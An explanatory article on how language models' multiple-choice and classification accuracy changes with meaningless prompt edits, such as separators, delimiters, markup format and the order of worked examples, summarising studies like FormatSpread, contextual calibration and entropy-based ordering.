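# Sensitivity of language models to meaningless formatting and answer-order changes

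## What the model is asked to do and what counts as a meaningless change

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give different answers to the same question when a meaningless detail of the surrounding text changes. Such details include an extra space, the punctuation after a label, capitalization, the order of the solved examples placed before the question, and the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. They have studied it mostly with multiple-choice tests because the answers are easy to score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) report that one model's accuracy differed by 76 percentage points between two layouts of the same task.

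Researchers want to know how a model arrives at a right answer when replacing a colon with a dash can change that answer to a wrong one. They also want to know whether stronger models are less sensitive to such changes, or score higher but remain just as sensitive.

### Tokens, prompts and worked examples

A prompt is the text that a model receives before it answers. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next. To produce a whole sentence, the software picks a token, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains. The software can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random, weighted by the probabilities. A setting called temperature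 controls how random the draw is.

This procedure does not separate a question from its layout. A colon or a line break reaches the model as a token, just as the word "Jupiter" does. Two strings that a person reads as the same question may even break into quite different tokens, as *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) notes about its own test material. Every edit therefore changes the input, so some shift in the probabilities is expected, but a shift large enough to change the answer needs explaining.

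A base model is trained only to predict text. Given a bare question, it may continue with another question, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Testers therefore put solved examples of the same task in the prompt, which makes an answer a more likely continuation. These are usually called few-shot examples, and "5-shot" means five of them. An instruction-tuned model has had further training in following requests, so it will answer a bare question, often in a full sentence. Testers commonly give these models solved examples too. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the examples and the question in a single user message, reasoning that real users do much the same.

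### One question, written four ways

Much of the evidence comes from a test called MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembled from practice exams and similar sources in 57 subjects. Every question has four options. The prompt opens with a line naming the subject, continues with up to five worked examples and closes with the question to be answered. Here is an invented prompt in that style, with two worked examples:

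```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer: B

What is the Sun mostly made of?
A. Iron
B. Oxygen
C. Carbon
D. Hydrogen
Answer: D

Which planet has the shortest day?
A. Saturn
B. Earth
C. Jupiter
D. Mars
Answer:
```

The string breaks off after the last "Answer:" because the model's job is to supply what follows. The right continuation is C.

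Now change a separator, the mark between a label and what belongs to it. With a dash for the colon, the last question reads:

```
Which planet has the shortest day?
A. Saturn
B. Earth
C. Jupiter
D. Mars
Answer -
```

The worked examples have to change in the same way as the question, or they would demonstrate a different layout. Sclar and colleagues apply each change throughout the prompt, so if the option labels change from A and B to I and II, any mention of "A or B" in the instructions becomes "I or II".

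Another possibility is to leave every character of the examples alone and swap their order:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

What is the Sun mostly made of?
A. Iron
B. Oxygen
C. Carbon
D. Hydrogen
Answer: D

Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer: B

Which planet has the shortest day?
A. Saturn
B. Earth
C. Jupiter
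D. Mars
Answer:
```

Or one can shuffle the options of the final question:

```
Which planet has the shortest day?
A. Jupiter
B. Mars
C. Saturn
D. Earth
Answer:
```

Unlike the other edits, this last one changes the correct letter, from C to A. A model must therefore change its letter to answer Jupiter both times. If it answers C both times, it has switched from Jupiter to Saturn.

### Three ways of reading off the answer

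Suppose that after "Answer:" the model gives C a probability of 0.30, A 0.12, D 0.06 and B 0.04. The remaining 0.48 goes to other continuations, including 0.35 to the word "The". The model's answer is C if we compare only the four letters, but "The" is the most probable continuation overall, and it doesn't identify an option.

Under first-token scoring, the model answered C. The tester compares the probabilities of only the four letters and takes the highest, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. When the valid answers are words or phrases, the tester can rank those by probability instead, which was the main method of Sclar and colleagues. The EleutherAI harness, a widely used testing program, for a time ranked each complete option, letter and text together, by adding up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. These methods take little compute and need no random sampling, but they can credit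 a model with an answer it would never have written. In the invented case, the most likely next token is "The", and Hugging Face gives an example in which a model earns the point even though its most likely token over the whole vocabulary is "Zygote".

The second method lets the model write and compares the start of its output with the expected string. Sclar and colleagues call their version exact prefix matching and ignore differences in case, spacing and line breaks. If the model writes "The planet with the shortest day is Jupiter", it scores zero because the output does not begin with C.

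A judge would accept that sentence. In this third method, a person or another language model reads the written answer alongside the question and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge and told it to ignore any explanation and look at the final choice. Because the judging model can make mistakes of its own, they also had three students grade a sample by hand.

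The choice of method matters most with instruction-tuned models, which tend to put the answer inside a phrase. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is the English article "A" but matches the letter of a wrong option. A new layout might change the phrase but not the answer, and the two mechanical methods could still mark it wrong. Hua and colleagues think much of the reported sensitivity arises this way, but others disagree.

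### Which edits preserve meaning

A meaning-preserving change is an edit that leaves the question, the options and the correct answer the same. Replacing a colon with a dash is a clear example. Sclar and colleagues tried to keep to such clear cases by writing a small grammar of prompt layouts. A layout consists of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Answer", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Two layouts count as equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptor words, so only capitals, separators, spacing and numbering style can vary. The permitted values are typical of prompts that people write, and extra rules exclude awkward combinations, such as a line break after each descriptor when the fields all sit on one line.

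Shuffling options is nearly as safe, with the obvious exception of an option that reads "both A and B".

Typos and missing words are harder to classify. Romanou and colleagues use a behavioural test in which an edit preserves meaning if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. They checked the riskiest kinds of edit, which were typos, deleted function words, and words run together or split apart. Three expert annotators labelled 35 cases for each combination of benchmark and edit type, and a model judged 2,400 cases in total. The model judged five to have lost essential information, for example because deleting "of" or "to" made a relation between quantities ambiguous, so the edits pass this test easily. But the test doesn't measure how much work it takes a reader to recover the question. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, and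 a person reading such a text would slow down and might make mistakes too. A drop in accuracy under heavy typos is therefore weaker evidence of something odd in the model than an equal drop from changing a colon.

Paraphrasing instructions can slightly change the task. Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o write 12 versions of the instructions for their multiple-choice tests and counted them all as equivalent. One version ends with "Response:", while another specifies the sentence the model should use to give its choice. The versions for a test about stories differ more, and one introduces every passage as a mystery or thriller, regardless of what it actually is. A slightly lower score with that prompt would not clearly be the model's fault.

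An unusual delimiter, the character placed between one worked example and the next, raises a different doubt because it may change how the prompt reads. Su and colleagues tried 30 delimiters, including the line break, the comma, "#", "&" and "?". They point out that users do have to choose one, which is a fair defense of testing a line break or a semicolon. But a question mark already has a meaning in a list of questions. If it replaces the break between the two examples above, the prompt contains "Answer: B?What is the Sun mostly made of?", and the first answer looks like a guess. In their MMLU test, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o had their lowest scores with "?". Two Llama models and a Qwen model had theirs with other characters, so the oddness of "?" can't fully explain the effect, but the size of the reported effect does depend partly on which changes are counted as meaningless.

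### Measuring the effect: spread and noise

The most common measure is the spread, which Sclar and colleagues define as a model's highest accuracy on a task minus its lowest, across a set of equivalent formats. For example, if a model scored 62%, 70% and 58% on a task under three layouts, its spread would be 70 − 58 = 12 points. A weakness of this measure is that it ignores every score between the highest and the lowest. A model that scores 70% under 99 layouts and 58% under one has the same spread as a model whose scores are scattered from 58% to 70%. For this reason some researchers, including Hua and colleagues, report the standard deviation across prompts, which would be lower for the first model.

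Spread also depends on how many formats are tested. If a fourth layout were added to the three above, a score of 66% would leave the spread at 12 points and a score of 51% would raise it to 19, but no score could lower it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 sampled formats to 20 would raise the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Su and colleagues also say that a richer set of delimiters could widen their gaps. A spread over 10 formats is therefore not comparable to a spread over 320, and any spread from a sample of formats is a lower bound on the spread a full search would find.

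Differences between scores can also arise by chance, because a test contains only a sample of the questions that could have been asked. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula for this sampling error. With accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 50% accuracy, it is 5 points for 100 questions, the minimum for a single MMLU subject, and 0.4 points for the whole test of roughly 14,000 questions. The gap between the highest and lowest scores includes the errors in both. If ten layouts had no effect at this accuracy and each were tested on its own fresh set of 100 questions, that gap would still average about 15 points. With twenty layouts, it would average about 19.

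In practice, testers run every layout on the same questions, which makes the comparison much less noisy because a hard question tends to be hard in any layout. The difference in accuracy then depends only on the questions that change from right to wrong or wrong to right. Suppose 10 questions in 100 change between two layouts, with gains and losses equally likely. The two totals will typically differ by about 3 points, and that difference is no evidence that one layout is better. With greedy decoding or first-token scoring, the ten changed answers would still be real effects of the layout, so accuracy can hide sensitivity as well as exaggerate it.

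If a model samples its tokens at random, a changed answer is weak evidence that the layout mattered, because some answers change when the tester runs the identical prompt again. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Wang found that prediction noise is typically the larger of the two in comparisons of two models on the same questions. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, a model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the published gap between two models. Testers can account for this by running the same prompt several times and checking whether changing the layout changes the answers more than repetition does. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of testing practice, likewise distinguishes repeating a prompt, which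 tests whether a computation is repeatable, from varying it, which tests whether the measurement is robust. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once, so they treat their figure for the variation due to prompts as an upper bound.

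## Experiments on spacing, separators and letter case

Before 2023, researchers who tested language models rarely said which prompt layout they had used, on the assumption that it made little difference. Sclar and colleagues checked this by keeping the task, the questions and the worked examples the same and varying only the layout. Their grammar allows four letter cases for a descriptor such as "Answer" (as written, title case, capitals or lower case), six numbering styles, several wrappers such as "(A)", "A." and "[A]", and long lists of separators and spacings. The grammar treats these two layouts as equivalent:

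```
Passage: <text>
Answer: <text>
```

```
PASSAGE - <text> || ANSWER - <text>
```

They applied the grammar to 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks with instructions written by people. Nineteen of the tasks are multiple-choice, and the other 34 ask for a label, such as the kind of stereotype a passage contains. Each task kept the same worked examples in the same order throughout, because changing the order can itself change the score. They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta; Falcon-7B, another open model, with and without instruction tuning; and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The main results come from ranking the valid answers by probability, except for GPT-3.5.

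With ten randomly chosen formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and on several it exceeded 70. The 76-point spread reported in the abstract is for LLaMA-2-13B. With 1,000 shared questions per task, chance alone would produce an average spread of less than 5 points across ten formats. The typical task therefore shows a real but modest effect, and the very large spreads come from a minority of tasks.

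### Searching for the best and worst layout

Ten formats are a small sample of what the grammar can produce, but testing hundreds of formats on every question is expensive. Sclar and colleagues therefore wrote a search program, FormatSpread, that spends most of its questions on the formats likeliest to be the best or the worst. It uses a method called Thompson sampling:

1. Give every format a starting guess about its accuracy, in the form of a probability distribution centred on the score of the task's original layout.
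2. Draw one number at random from each format's distribution and pick the format with the highest draw.
3. Run the model on a small batch of questions (20, in their comparison of search methods) that this format has not yet had, and update its distribution with the results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until half the budget is gone. Then spend the other half looking for the worst format, picking the lowest draw each time and keeping everything learned so far.

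If the original layout scores 60%, every format starts with the distribution Beta(7.5, 5), whose mean is 7.5/12.5, or 0.60. The first number acts as a count of right answers and the second as a count of wrong ones. If a format gets 15 of its first 20 questions right, its distribution becomes Beta(22.5, 10), with a mean of 0.69. If it gets only 8 right, its distribution becomes Beta(15.5, 17), with a mean of 0.48, and it will seldom produce the highest draw again. A format with few results has a wide distribution, so it still occasionally produces a high draw and is tested again.

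With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 answers, this method found a pair of formats whose true spread was within 1 point of the widest available. Dividing the questions equally among the formats came within 4 points. Sclar and colleagues got these figures by rescoring the chosen formats on all the data, which matters because a format may score best on a few questions by chance.

FormatSpread needs no access to a model's internals, so it also works on commercial models. For GPT-3.5, searching over 320 formats cost under $10 per task on average. The median spread across tasks was 6.4 points, a quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 14.8 points, and the largest spread was 56 points.

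### Removing two colons

The most striking single edit is in a task numbered 280, in which the model reads a short passage and says whether the stereotype in it concerns gender, profession, race or religion. These are the two layouts:

```
passage:<text>
 answer:<text>
```

```
passage <text>
 answer <text>
```

Accuracy was 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them.

The score of 4.3% is far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing at random among four labels. A model could score this low by, for instance, giving nearly every passage the same uncommon label. In that case, the colons would have disrupted how the model chose among the labels, and the score would be weak evidence of whether it understood the passage.

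The same edit had the opposite effect under exact prefix matching, where the model writes its answer. Accuracy was 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without. With the colons, the model therefore wrote the right label for most passages but ranked it first for hardly any, although one would expect it to write the label it ranks first.

A mismatch over spaces might explain this. As printed, the colon layout has nothing between "answer:" and the label. When the model writes its answer freely, it can add a space there, which prefix matching ignores. Ranking scores each label as a fixed string, and if that string lacks the space, it may consist of tokens that the model has rarely seen in that position. Task 317 fits this guess, since adding a space after a double colon raised accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8% under ranking, while in a very similar layout the written answers were better without the space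 (54.6% against 24.5%). Task 904 doesn't fit, because removing the space after a double colon raised accuracy by 20 points under ranking, so spaces can be at most part of the explanation.

These cases come from a table of large effects, and most single edits change accuracy much less. Sclar and colleagues sampled 30 single edits per task and found that 11% of them changed accuracy by 5 percentage points or more when the model ranked the answer options, and 24% did when it wrote its answer.

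They also tested whether any single component of a format predicts the score. They ran LLaMA-2-7B on 500 random formats for each of 31 tasks and grouped the results by separator, letter case and other components. On 43% of the tasks, at least two separators gave clearly different scores, meaning that the middle halves of their score distributions didn't overlap. The share was 45% for numbering style but only 3% for letter case. Letter case can still matter a good deal in a particular prompt, though there is no general rule about which case is better. In task 322, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%, while in task 279 changing to capitals raised it from 37.2% to 44.1%.

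### No smooth path, and no layout that suits every model

If similar formats had similar scores, a tester could find a good one by making small edits and keeping those that help. Sclar and colleagues tested this with chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last. They sampled 300 chains for each of 24 tasks. Accuracy rose twice or fell twice in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others.

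Those are almost exactly the rates that chance would produce. Three different numbers can be arranged in six orders, and only two of those steadily rise or fall. Suppose instead that each edit had a fixed effect, so that a dash always lowered the score by 3 points and capitals always raised it by 2. If gains and losses were equally common, two edits to different parts of the layout would move the score in the same direction half the time, and the rate would be nearer 50%. The observed rate of about a third is what we would see if each layout's score were random and independent of its neighbours' scores. The effect of a dash therefore depends on the rest of the prompt, and a tester can't measure each mark's effect separately and add them up.

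A format's performance with one model is also a poor predictor of its performance with another. When one of two formats did worse with LLaMA-2-7B, the same format did worse with LLaMA-2-13B in 57% of cases and with Falcon-7B in 56%, where chance would give 50%. Even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the ranking of the two formats matched only 61% of the time.

This complicates comparisons between models. Sclar and colleagues took cases where one model beat another by at least 2 points under one format and checked whether the other model won by at least 2 points under a different format. The probability of such a reversal was about 14%, both for LLaMA-2-13B against LLaMA-2-70B and for LLaMA-2-7B against Falcon-7B. When a reversal occurred, both the original result and the reversed one were statistically significant in 76% of cases for the first pair and 47% for the second.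 The choice of format can therefore determine which model ranks higher on a leaderboard, even when all models are tested with the same format.

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on newer models with a similar set of formats. On ten of the tasks, the average spread over formats was 16 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the original result wasn't limited to 2023 models. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 averaged only 3 and 4.5 points, though the spread reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

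### Thirty delimiters

Su and colleagues changed something even smaller, the delimiter between worked examples, and left the text of the questions and examples alone. These are the results for their 30 delimiters on MMLU, with accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Mean of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 (&) | 52.0 (line break) | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8 (?) | 60.2 (!) | 43.4 |
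| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1 ($) | 65.0 (!) | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 (?) | 78.6 (@) | 69.3 |

These gaps are too large to be sampling error on a test the size of MMLU, but their pattern differs from model to model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the line break and the exclamation mark score well above the other 28 characters, which all fall between 34% and 44%. Replacing the line break, the usual choice, with almost any other character therefore lowers accuracy considerably. Gemma shows the reverse pattern on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, where 29 delimiters score between 79% and 82% and only the question mark drops lower, to 65%. Both spreads exceed 16 points, but a Gemma user who avoided question marks would see little variation on that test.

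The scores may also be lower than the models could achieve, since Su and colleagues say that their set-up doesn't aim for any model's best score. Their configuration also removes the usual space between "Answer:" and its letter, in both the examples and the question. The models therefore had a slightly unusual prompt even before the delimiter changed, and they might be steadier with a more familiar one.

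Su and colleagues write that changing the delimiter can put any model in the lead, but their appendix supports a weaker claim. When the three small open models all use the same delimiter, Qwen comes first with 25 of the characters and Gemma with five (the line break, "#", "$", "&" and ";"). Llama-3.1-8B never comes first, so it can lead only if its rivals get a worse delimiter than it does, which is an unfair comparison. Still, switching from a line break to an exclamation mark changes the winner from Gemma to Qwen.

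For the open models, the lowest scores could not come from answers that the testing software failed to read, because it used first-token scoring, which always yields an answer. Su and colleagues couldn't do this with GPT-4o because OpenAI's interface didn't give them the probabilities, so they let it write and then searched the output with a pattern. The pattern accepts a letter at the start of the output or after a phrase like "the answer is". The letter must be followed by a full stop, white space or the end of the output, though a closing bracket may come in between. The pattern therefore accepts "C" and "C." but not "C?".

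That makes GPT-4o's worst result look doubtful. In the question-mark prompt, a question mark follows the answer letter in the worked examples, and a model that copied the pattern would write "C?" and score zero. If GPT-4o's real accuracy had stayed at 70%, losing a little over half of its answers this way would lower its score to 33%. Its next-lowest scores, 48.9% with the colon and 61.0% with the exclamation mark, also came with marks that people often write straight after a word. But people write the comma and semicolon that way too, and GPT-4o scored a normal 69% and 70% with those. Su and colleagues don't report how many outputs failed to match, so we can't tell whether this explains the low scores. Without the three suspect characters, GPT-4o ranges from 65.1% to 78.6%. That 13.5-point gap is a safer figure to quote than the published 45.6, though unread answers could also account for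 some of it.

#### Telling the model what the delimiter is

As a remedy, Su and colleagues also tried stating in the prompt's opening line which character separates the examples. In the MMLU row of their results table, the "Yes" and "No" labels are swapped, and so are two of the gains. Averages recomputed from the full results in the appendix show MMLU gains of 14.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B (from 49.7% to 63.9%), 2.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.9 for Llama-3.1-70B.

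They describe this as making the models more robust, which is only partly true. Qwen's range on MMLU shrank from 25 points to 16, but the range hardly changed for Llama-3.1-8B (18.3 points before, 17.5 after) or for the 70B model. On CommonsenseQA, the average for Llama-3.1-8B nearly doubled, from 29.9% to 57.8%, but its range grew from 29 points to 46. Even with a higher average, a user who doesn't know which delimiters to avoid can lose many points by choosing a bad one.

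Naming the delimiter may not be what helped on CommonsenseQA. For MMLU, Su and colleagues reworded an existing introductory line, but for CommonsenseQA they added a new one, so part of the gain may come from having any introduction at all. Testing an introduction that didn't mention the delimiter would have shown whether it did.

### From cause to mechanism

Experiments like these are good at establishing cause. If two prompts differ only in a colon, and the tester scores them by a method with no randomness, then the colon caused any difference in their scores. In a survey of prompts collected from users, the difference might instead arise because people who write colons also ask harder questions. The colon's effect is established only for that model, task and set of worked examples, and the results from chains of edits are a reason not to generalize further.

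These experiments are much less useful for explaining how the colon changed the scores, because several different processes would produce the same results. The edit might change how the text breaks into tokens, or make the prompt resemble a kind of document in which wrong answers are common. It might make the model more likely to choose one label regardless of the question. Or it might change only how the model words its answer, not which answer it chooses.

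There is fairly direct evidence that tokenization causes some of this sensitivity. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model with an ordinary tokenizer on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and varied only the white space at the end of the prompt. Across nine endings, the model's success rate ranged from 0% to 34%, and two endings with line breaks brought it to nearly zero. Tokenizers often store a stretch of white space and the text after it as a single token. When a prompt stops in the middle of such a stretch, the model has to continue from a split that was rare in its training data. This explains the effect of edits at the end of a prompt well, but it less obviously explains the effect of changing "&" to "!" between worked examples several lines earlier.

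Models may also do better with delimiters that were common in their training data. Su and colleagues counted delimiters in a public instruction-tuning dataset and found that 67% were line breaks, which would explain why Llama-3.1-8B does best with the line break. But the dataset belongs to a different family of models, and GPT-4o scored slightly below its average with the line break.

Prompt length seems unlikely to explain the sensitivity to formatting. Sclar and colleagues found practically no correlation between the average length of a task's prompts and its spread when they ranked the answers (r = −0.02). *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports a more direct test, which padded differently laid-out prompts to nearly the same number of tokens. The average sensitivity score was 0.391 over all the prompts and 0.394 over those whose token counts matched to within 5%.

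### Markdown, JSON and the models of 2026

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, wrote the same prompts as plain text, Markdown (headings marked with "#"), YAML (indented lines of names and values) and JSON (everything in braces and quotation marks). On MMLU, an early version of GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown, while a version of GPT-4 did better with Markdown (81.3%) than with JSON (73.9%).

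Some of He and colleagues' other comparisons are harder to interpret. In a task of extracting names from financial documents, the YAML prompt printed in the paper lacks the short sample answer and the instruction on what to write if there are no names, both of which appear in the other three prompts. GPT-3.5 did worst with YAML on that task, possibly because of these omissions. In their most extreme result, one version of GPT-4 scored 76% on HumanEval with plain text but 22% with JSON. They looked at the JSON outputs and found that the model mostly wrote out its reasoning and then stopped without producing any code.

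*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) treats format sensitivity as an unsolved problem, but tests of markup on recent models mostly find small effects. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026) compares context files in YAML, Markdown, JSON and a newer notation called TOON. Averaged over all models, the four formats scored between 72.3% and 75.4%, with no significant difference. Some models varied more. Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 86% to 92% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from 72% to 84%, while GPT-5.2 stayed within 2 points. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test of document work for businesses, switching tables between HTML and Markdown generally made a modest difference. The GPT models did as well or better with HTML, while results for the Claude models were mixed.

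Two side experiments come closer to the earlier work on separators. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) reports no notable difference between separating list items with commas, semicolons or vertical bars. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) tested five ways of marking off segments of text, and accuracy varied by 2.6 points for Gemma-4-31B and 3.7 points for Qwen-3.6-27B. Those figures are averages over 15 tasks, so a gain on one task can cancel a loss on another. They aren't comparable with the figures from Sclar and colleagues, who measured spread on each task separately and, in some searches, across 320 formats.

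The largest recent effect was found in very long prompts. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) generated an 8,780-entry encyclopedia of an invented universe and presented the same facts as Markdown, plain text, prose or tables. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, recalled the facts almost perfectly in every format up to roughly 64,000 tokens. Beyond that length, accuracy varied by format, and at 128,000 tokens one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between its best and worst formats. No format was best throughout, and the best format for one model could be the worst for another.

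Some of this may be due to length. Eliav found that markup can use 22% to 37% more tokens than plain text, and that the gaps between formats widened as the input approached the model's context limit. Near that limit, a format that uses more tokens may do worse simply because it is longer.

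## Experiments on the order of the worked examples

Four worked examples can be arranged in a prompt in 24 orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 with two positive and two negative sentences from SST-2, a test in which the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 0.1 billion to 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Given the same four examples, the same model labelled over 85% of the test sentences correctly with some orders and about 50% with others.

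The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored above 90% with its best order, comparable to models trained on more than 60,000 labelled sentences, so its low scores with other orders don't show a lack of ability. Most of the failing orders made the model strongly favour one answer. About half the sentences in SST-2 are positive, so a model that answers "positive" nearly every time scores about 50%, the same as random guessing.

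An order that works well for one model may not work well for another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. Lu and colleagues also ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 was 0.05. This low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the largest model scored about 94% on SST-2 with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, or one or two of the 256 test sentences, so its ranking of the orders must have been close to arbitrary. Its accuracy varied more on Subj, a test of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where the standard deviation was 7.3 points.

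### Three biases in GPT-3

Earlier the same year, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) reported in *Calibrate Before Use* that changing only the order of the worked examples could move the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 from 54.3% to 93.4%. They attributed the instability of prompts with worked examples to three biases.

Majority-label bias is a tendency to give answers that are frequent among the examples. In a test of factual recall, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, although only 24.7% should have. Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and then a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of the sentences negative. Common-token bias is a tendency to choose words that are frequent in the training text. In a test with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times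 as often as "artist".

Of the three biases, only recency bias depends directly on order, and it can't fully explain the effect of order. Zhao and colleagues also tried a prompt with just two examples, one of each label. Accuracy was 88.5% when the positive example came last and 51.3% when the negative one did. If recency were the only bias, both orders should do about equally badly, because each would tilt the answers towards its last label. Perhaps the better order worked because recency bias offset an existing tilt towards negative answers.

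### Correcting the tilt with "N/A"

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, measures a prompt's bias toward one label and corrects for it. They replace the review to be labelled with a string with no content, such as "N/A". With one of their two-example prompts, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, rather than a neutral 50%. They then divide each label's probability for a real review by that label's probability for "N/A", and choose the label with the larger result.

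Suppose the model gives a new review 58% for positive and 42% for negative. Dividing these by 61.8% and 38.2% gives 0.94 and 1.10, so the corrected answer is negative. In effect, the correction raises the threshold for answering "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. For another prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that the best threshold was 68%, which would give 94% accuracy. With that prompt, the model's probabilities distinguished positive reviews from negative ones very well, and the errors came mostly from where the threshold was set.

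The calibration averaged over three content-free inputs. With four examples, it raised the largest GPT-3's average accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% on AGNews, a test of sorting news by topic, and cut the standard deviation across five sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. The 2.7-billion-parameter version improved from 59.1% to 79.9% on SST-2, but its standard deviation fell only from 10.2 to 7.8. On TREC, which sorts questions by type, that model's standard deviation rose from 11.5 to 13.2.

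Those deviations measure variation across different sets of examples, each in one arbitrary order. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of order by applying the correction to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with two examples in every possible order. Accuracy rose considerably, but the variance stayed high. If order only shifted the threshold, and "N/A" measured that shift exactly, the correction would have removed nearly all of the variance. So either order also affects how well the model tells the labels apart, or "N/A" measures the shift imprecisely.

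Some evidence suggests that calibration is imprecise. In a test with one worked example, Zhao and colleagues got 74.2% accuracy on SST-2 when they calibrated with "N/A", 69.1% with "the" and 79.4% with "the man.", against 66.5% with no calibration. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later version that instead uses random words from the task's own texts, and reports that both versions can misjudge the bias when the task is to classify several sentences together.

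### Choosing an order by entropy

Lu and colleagues proposed choosing a good order in advance, without any labelled data beyond the examples themselves:

1. Give the model each of the 24 prompts and let it continue writing. It produces new reviews in the same style, with labels.
2. Discard the labels, which may be wrong, and pool the reviews into a "probing set".
3. For each order, have the model label the whole probing set, and compute the share *p*(*v*) of reviews that get each label *v*.
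4. Score the order by the entropy of these shares, GlobalE = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), and keep the four orders with the highest scores.

Entropy is highest when the labels are evenly divided. Suppose the probing set has 20 reviews. If one order leads to 19 positive labels and one negative, its score is −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.20. If another leads to 11 positive and nine negative, its score is 0.69, almost the maximum for two labels, so the method ranks the second order higher. A variant called LocalE computes the entropy of the model's probabilities for each review and averages the results, which gives low scores to orders that make the model almost certain about every review.

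These are some of the results, as mean accuracy in per cent:

| Model and test | All orders tried | Four chosen by GlobalE | Four truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B, SST-2 | 66.8 | 81.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-3 2.7B, SST-2 | 78.0 | 80.2 | 89.8 |
| GPT-3 175B, SST-2 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-3 175B, Subj | 71.2 | 76.3 | 81.1 |

Across eleven tests, GlobalE improved accuracy by 13% on average in relative terms (so 60% would become about 68%), and LocalE by 9.6%.

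GlobalE doesn't measure whether the labels are right. An order that made the model label reviews by coin toss would get nearly the top score. The method works because bad orders usually make the model give mostly one label, but it could mislead on a task where one label really is much more common. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that GlobalE also needs a fixed list of labels, so it is undefined for open-ended answers.

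Choosing better examples can also reduce sensitivity to their order. *Finding Support Examples for In-Context Learning* (2023) compared carefully chosen examples with random ones, each in eight random orders. Accuracy varied much less across orders with the chosen examples, although a few orders still reduced it to the level of guessing.

### Does order matter as much as the choice of examples?

Researchers have generally put more effort into choosing examples than into ordering them. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether that priority is right. For each task, they built 10 sets of examples and put every set in 10 orders, which gave 100 accuracy scores. To make the orders comparable across sets, they sorted each set in a standard way (for classification, by label and then alphabetically) before applying the same 10 rearrangements. They measured order sensitivity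 as the standard deviation of accuracy across the 10 orders of one set, averaged over the sets, and selection sensitivity as the standard deviation across the 10 sets in one order, averaged over the orders.

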